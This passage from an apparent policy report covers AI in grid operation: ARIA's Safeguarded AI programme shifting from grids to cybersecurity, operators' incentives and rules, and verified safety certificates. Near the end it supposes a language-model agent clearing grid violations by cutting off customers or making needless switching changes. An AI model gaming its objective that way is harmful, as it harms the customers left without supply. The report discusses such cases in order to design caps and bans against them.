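where k is a positive number. Take V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2kx²

This is negative whenever x is not zero, so the frequency returns to normal from any starting point in this model, and nobody has to simulate every possible disturbance. For a real grid, x would be a list of thousands of frequencies, voltages and angles, and a person could not write down V. An AI system could search for a suitable V, and a small trusted program could check that it had the required properties.

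The certificate holds only for the equations it covers. In Spain, each plant that disconnected changed those equations by removing voltage control. A useful certificate would have to account for plants disconnecting, including when the rules require them to stay connected.

### ARIA's turn from grids to cybersecurity

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. One part would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would try the results on real problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes the archived call for the third part, which lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications.

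The grid project was SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. Electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could together provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but a central program can't easily send instructions to millions of devices. SAGEflex worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn to coordinate by trial and error. According to Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a lack of safety guarantees has prevented system operators and the companies that pool such devices from adopting the method. According to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project aimed to give operators confidence in safeguarded AI. The university lists its dates as February 27, 2025 to May 26, 2026.

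This is the most direct statement that operators want verification, but it comes from researchers who were funded to supply it. Their project also concerns small devices at the edge of the grid, which ISOs mostly don't dispatch individually. Even if it had succeeded completely, it would not have tested whether an operator would let verified AI set the output of large plants under the N-1 rule.

ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme meant to train specialized AI systems, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. A dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple had come to expect that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.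 ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

The second change affected grids. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, meaning software that controls physical equipment. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few of the best teams. In May 2026 it published the revised thesis, which focuses first on cybersecurity, then issued a call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on May 20. ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme's current page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, counts grid balancing among the fields where the benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

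ARIA's stated reasons don't include a lack of interest from grid operators. The applications work was supposed to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a verified "gatekeeper" instead of a general chatbot. ARIA had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says events proved this wrong. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Both reasons would apply even if operators had been eager to buy.

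The change doesn't show that they were eager, either, because a funder can list the demonstrations it hopes for without any operator committing to them. The strongest hint about grids as customers is that Dalrymple preferred software partly because results come back much faster in information technology. NESO's inertia proposal took 14 months to win approval, so a programme due to end in 2027 had good reason to look elsewhere. As a result, operators will see fewer public demonstrations of verified AI on a grid and will have less evidence to show their regulators.

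Grids may still benefit from the work through a formally verified firewall, which was Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration. It would protect internet connections, including those that power grids use. An operator could buy such a product without changing how it dispatches power.

### What pushes operators towards any AI

Growing demand and long queues of connection requests give ISOs reasons to use AI that have little to do with safety theory. Tools that read applications save staff time and better forecasts reduce surprises, and an ISO can use both without changing how it treats risk.

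ISOs have a weaker financial incentive to adopt AI than a private company would. They recover their running costs, including software, through charges on the users of their grids and markets. If an AI system made dispatch cheaper, the savings would go to market participants and their customers. An ISO can therefore afford a useful tool but earns no profit from it, and it has to justify the expense to its members and regulators. Those groups do press for savings, as the disputes over reserves in Texas and skipped batteries in Britain showed.

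ERCOT describes several practical obstacles to using AI. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or spread over separate systems, and it calls fixing this the top priority. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools. NERC's cybersecurity standards also restrict its use of cloud computing, and ERCOT thinks some definitions in those standards may need revision before critical systems can run in the cloud. PJM can't use outside services unless they show they can protect its confidential data.

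These security rules affect large language models more than small neural networks. A network of a few hundred neurons that predicts a dispatch can run on an ISO's own computers. The strongest language models usually run in their developers' data centres, so an agent built on one would have to send grid data outside the ISO. An ISO could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, as *PowerAgentBench-SS* did with three of its agents, but the ISO would have to buy the hardware and might have to settle for a weaker model.

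### What would make verification worth buying

ISOs have a reason to want checkable AI because they must give NERC's auditors evidence of compliance and face large penalties for violations. But an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report on a New York audit of utilities' AI use that found risk in a "growing dependency". ERCOT says that difficulty interpreting and explaining AI has slowed its own adoption.

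An auditor checking compliance with the N-1 rule needs a saved contingency analysis, whatever method produced the dispatch. If a neural network produced it, the auditor doesn't need an explanation of how. Explanations matter more when operators use AI advice on something no solver can check, such as whether a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor or a real emergency.

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The paper is nonbinding guidance, and companies' obligations still come from the ordinary reliability and cybersecurity standards.

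Limits on liability, however, give ISOs less reason to pay for a proof as protection against lawsuits over blackouts. ISO tariffs generally protect the ISO from claims for damages except in cases of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, and in 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity. These protections may also make it easier to try new tools. They don't remove NERC's penalties, though FERC has allowed ISOs to ask, case by case, to recover those from others. A large blackout would still damage an ISO's reputation and lead to a political inquiry.

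European law could give operators a further reason for caution. The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. This might include a model that kept a grid within its security limits, but would not include a chatbot that searched manuals. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027. They are too recent to explain why operators have been cautious so far. They also require much less than Dalrymple's proposal, because a provider can meet them with testing, records and supervision, without a mathematical proof.

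In most current uses of AI, a grid operator can get the assurance it needs by keeping a person or a conventional solver in charge. Verifying the AI system itself becomes valuable when neither can keep up, as in corrective control within seconds of an outage or the coordination of millions of small devices. Operators have the least experience with these uses, so a supplier would have to persuade them to accept a new task and a new kind of evidence at the same time.

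### Where restraint might have a use

None of these incentives rewards an ISO for optimizing less. Auditors check whether the ISO stays within limits, and its duty to choose the least-cost dispatch makes it harder to defend optimizing less on purpose. Security rules and liability apply in the same way however hard a program searches. ERCOT's tool for finding bad inputs could address errors in the objective directly, without raising the cost of every dispatch.

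Language-model agents are a more plausible place for restraint than SCED, which has a precise objective and a fixed set of choices. An agent told only to clear all violations could do so by cutting off customers, since a lightly loaded grid has fewer overloaded lines. It might also make dozens of switching changes where one would do. *Grid-Agent* reports that its system preferred a few effective actions that did not disrupt supply, and describes this as desirable. An operator could cap the number of actions an agent may propose, or have it stop at the first plan that passes the security check instead of searching for one with a better score.

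Such a cap would cost little, because the agent would be giving advice in unusual situations, not setting the price of every megawatt-hour. Engineers would probably first forbid the harmful actions outright. A ban on disconnecting customers without approval, for example, is easy to state and audit. A general instruction not to try too hard would be useful mainly against harmful actions that nobody had thought to ban.
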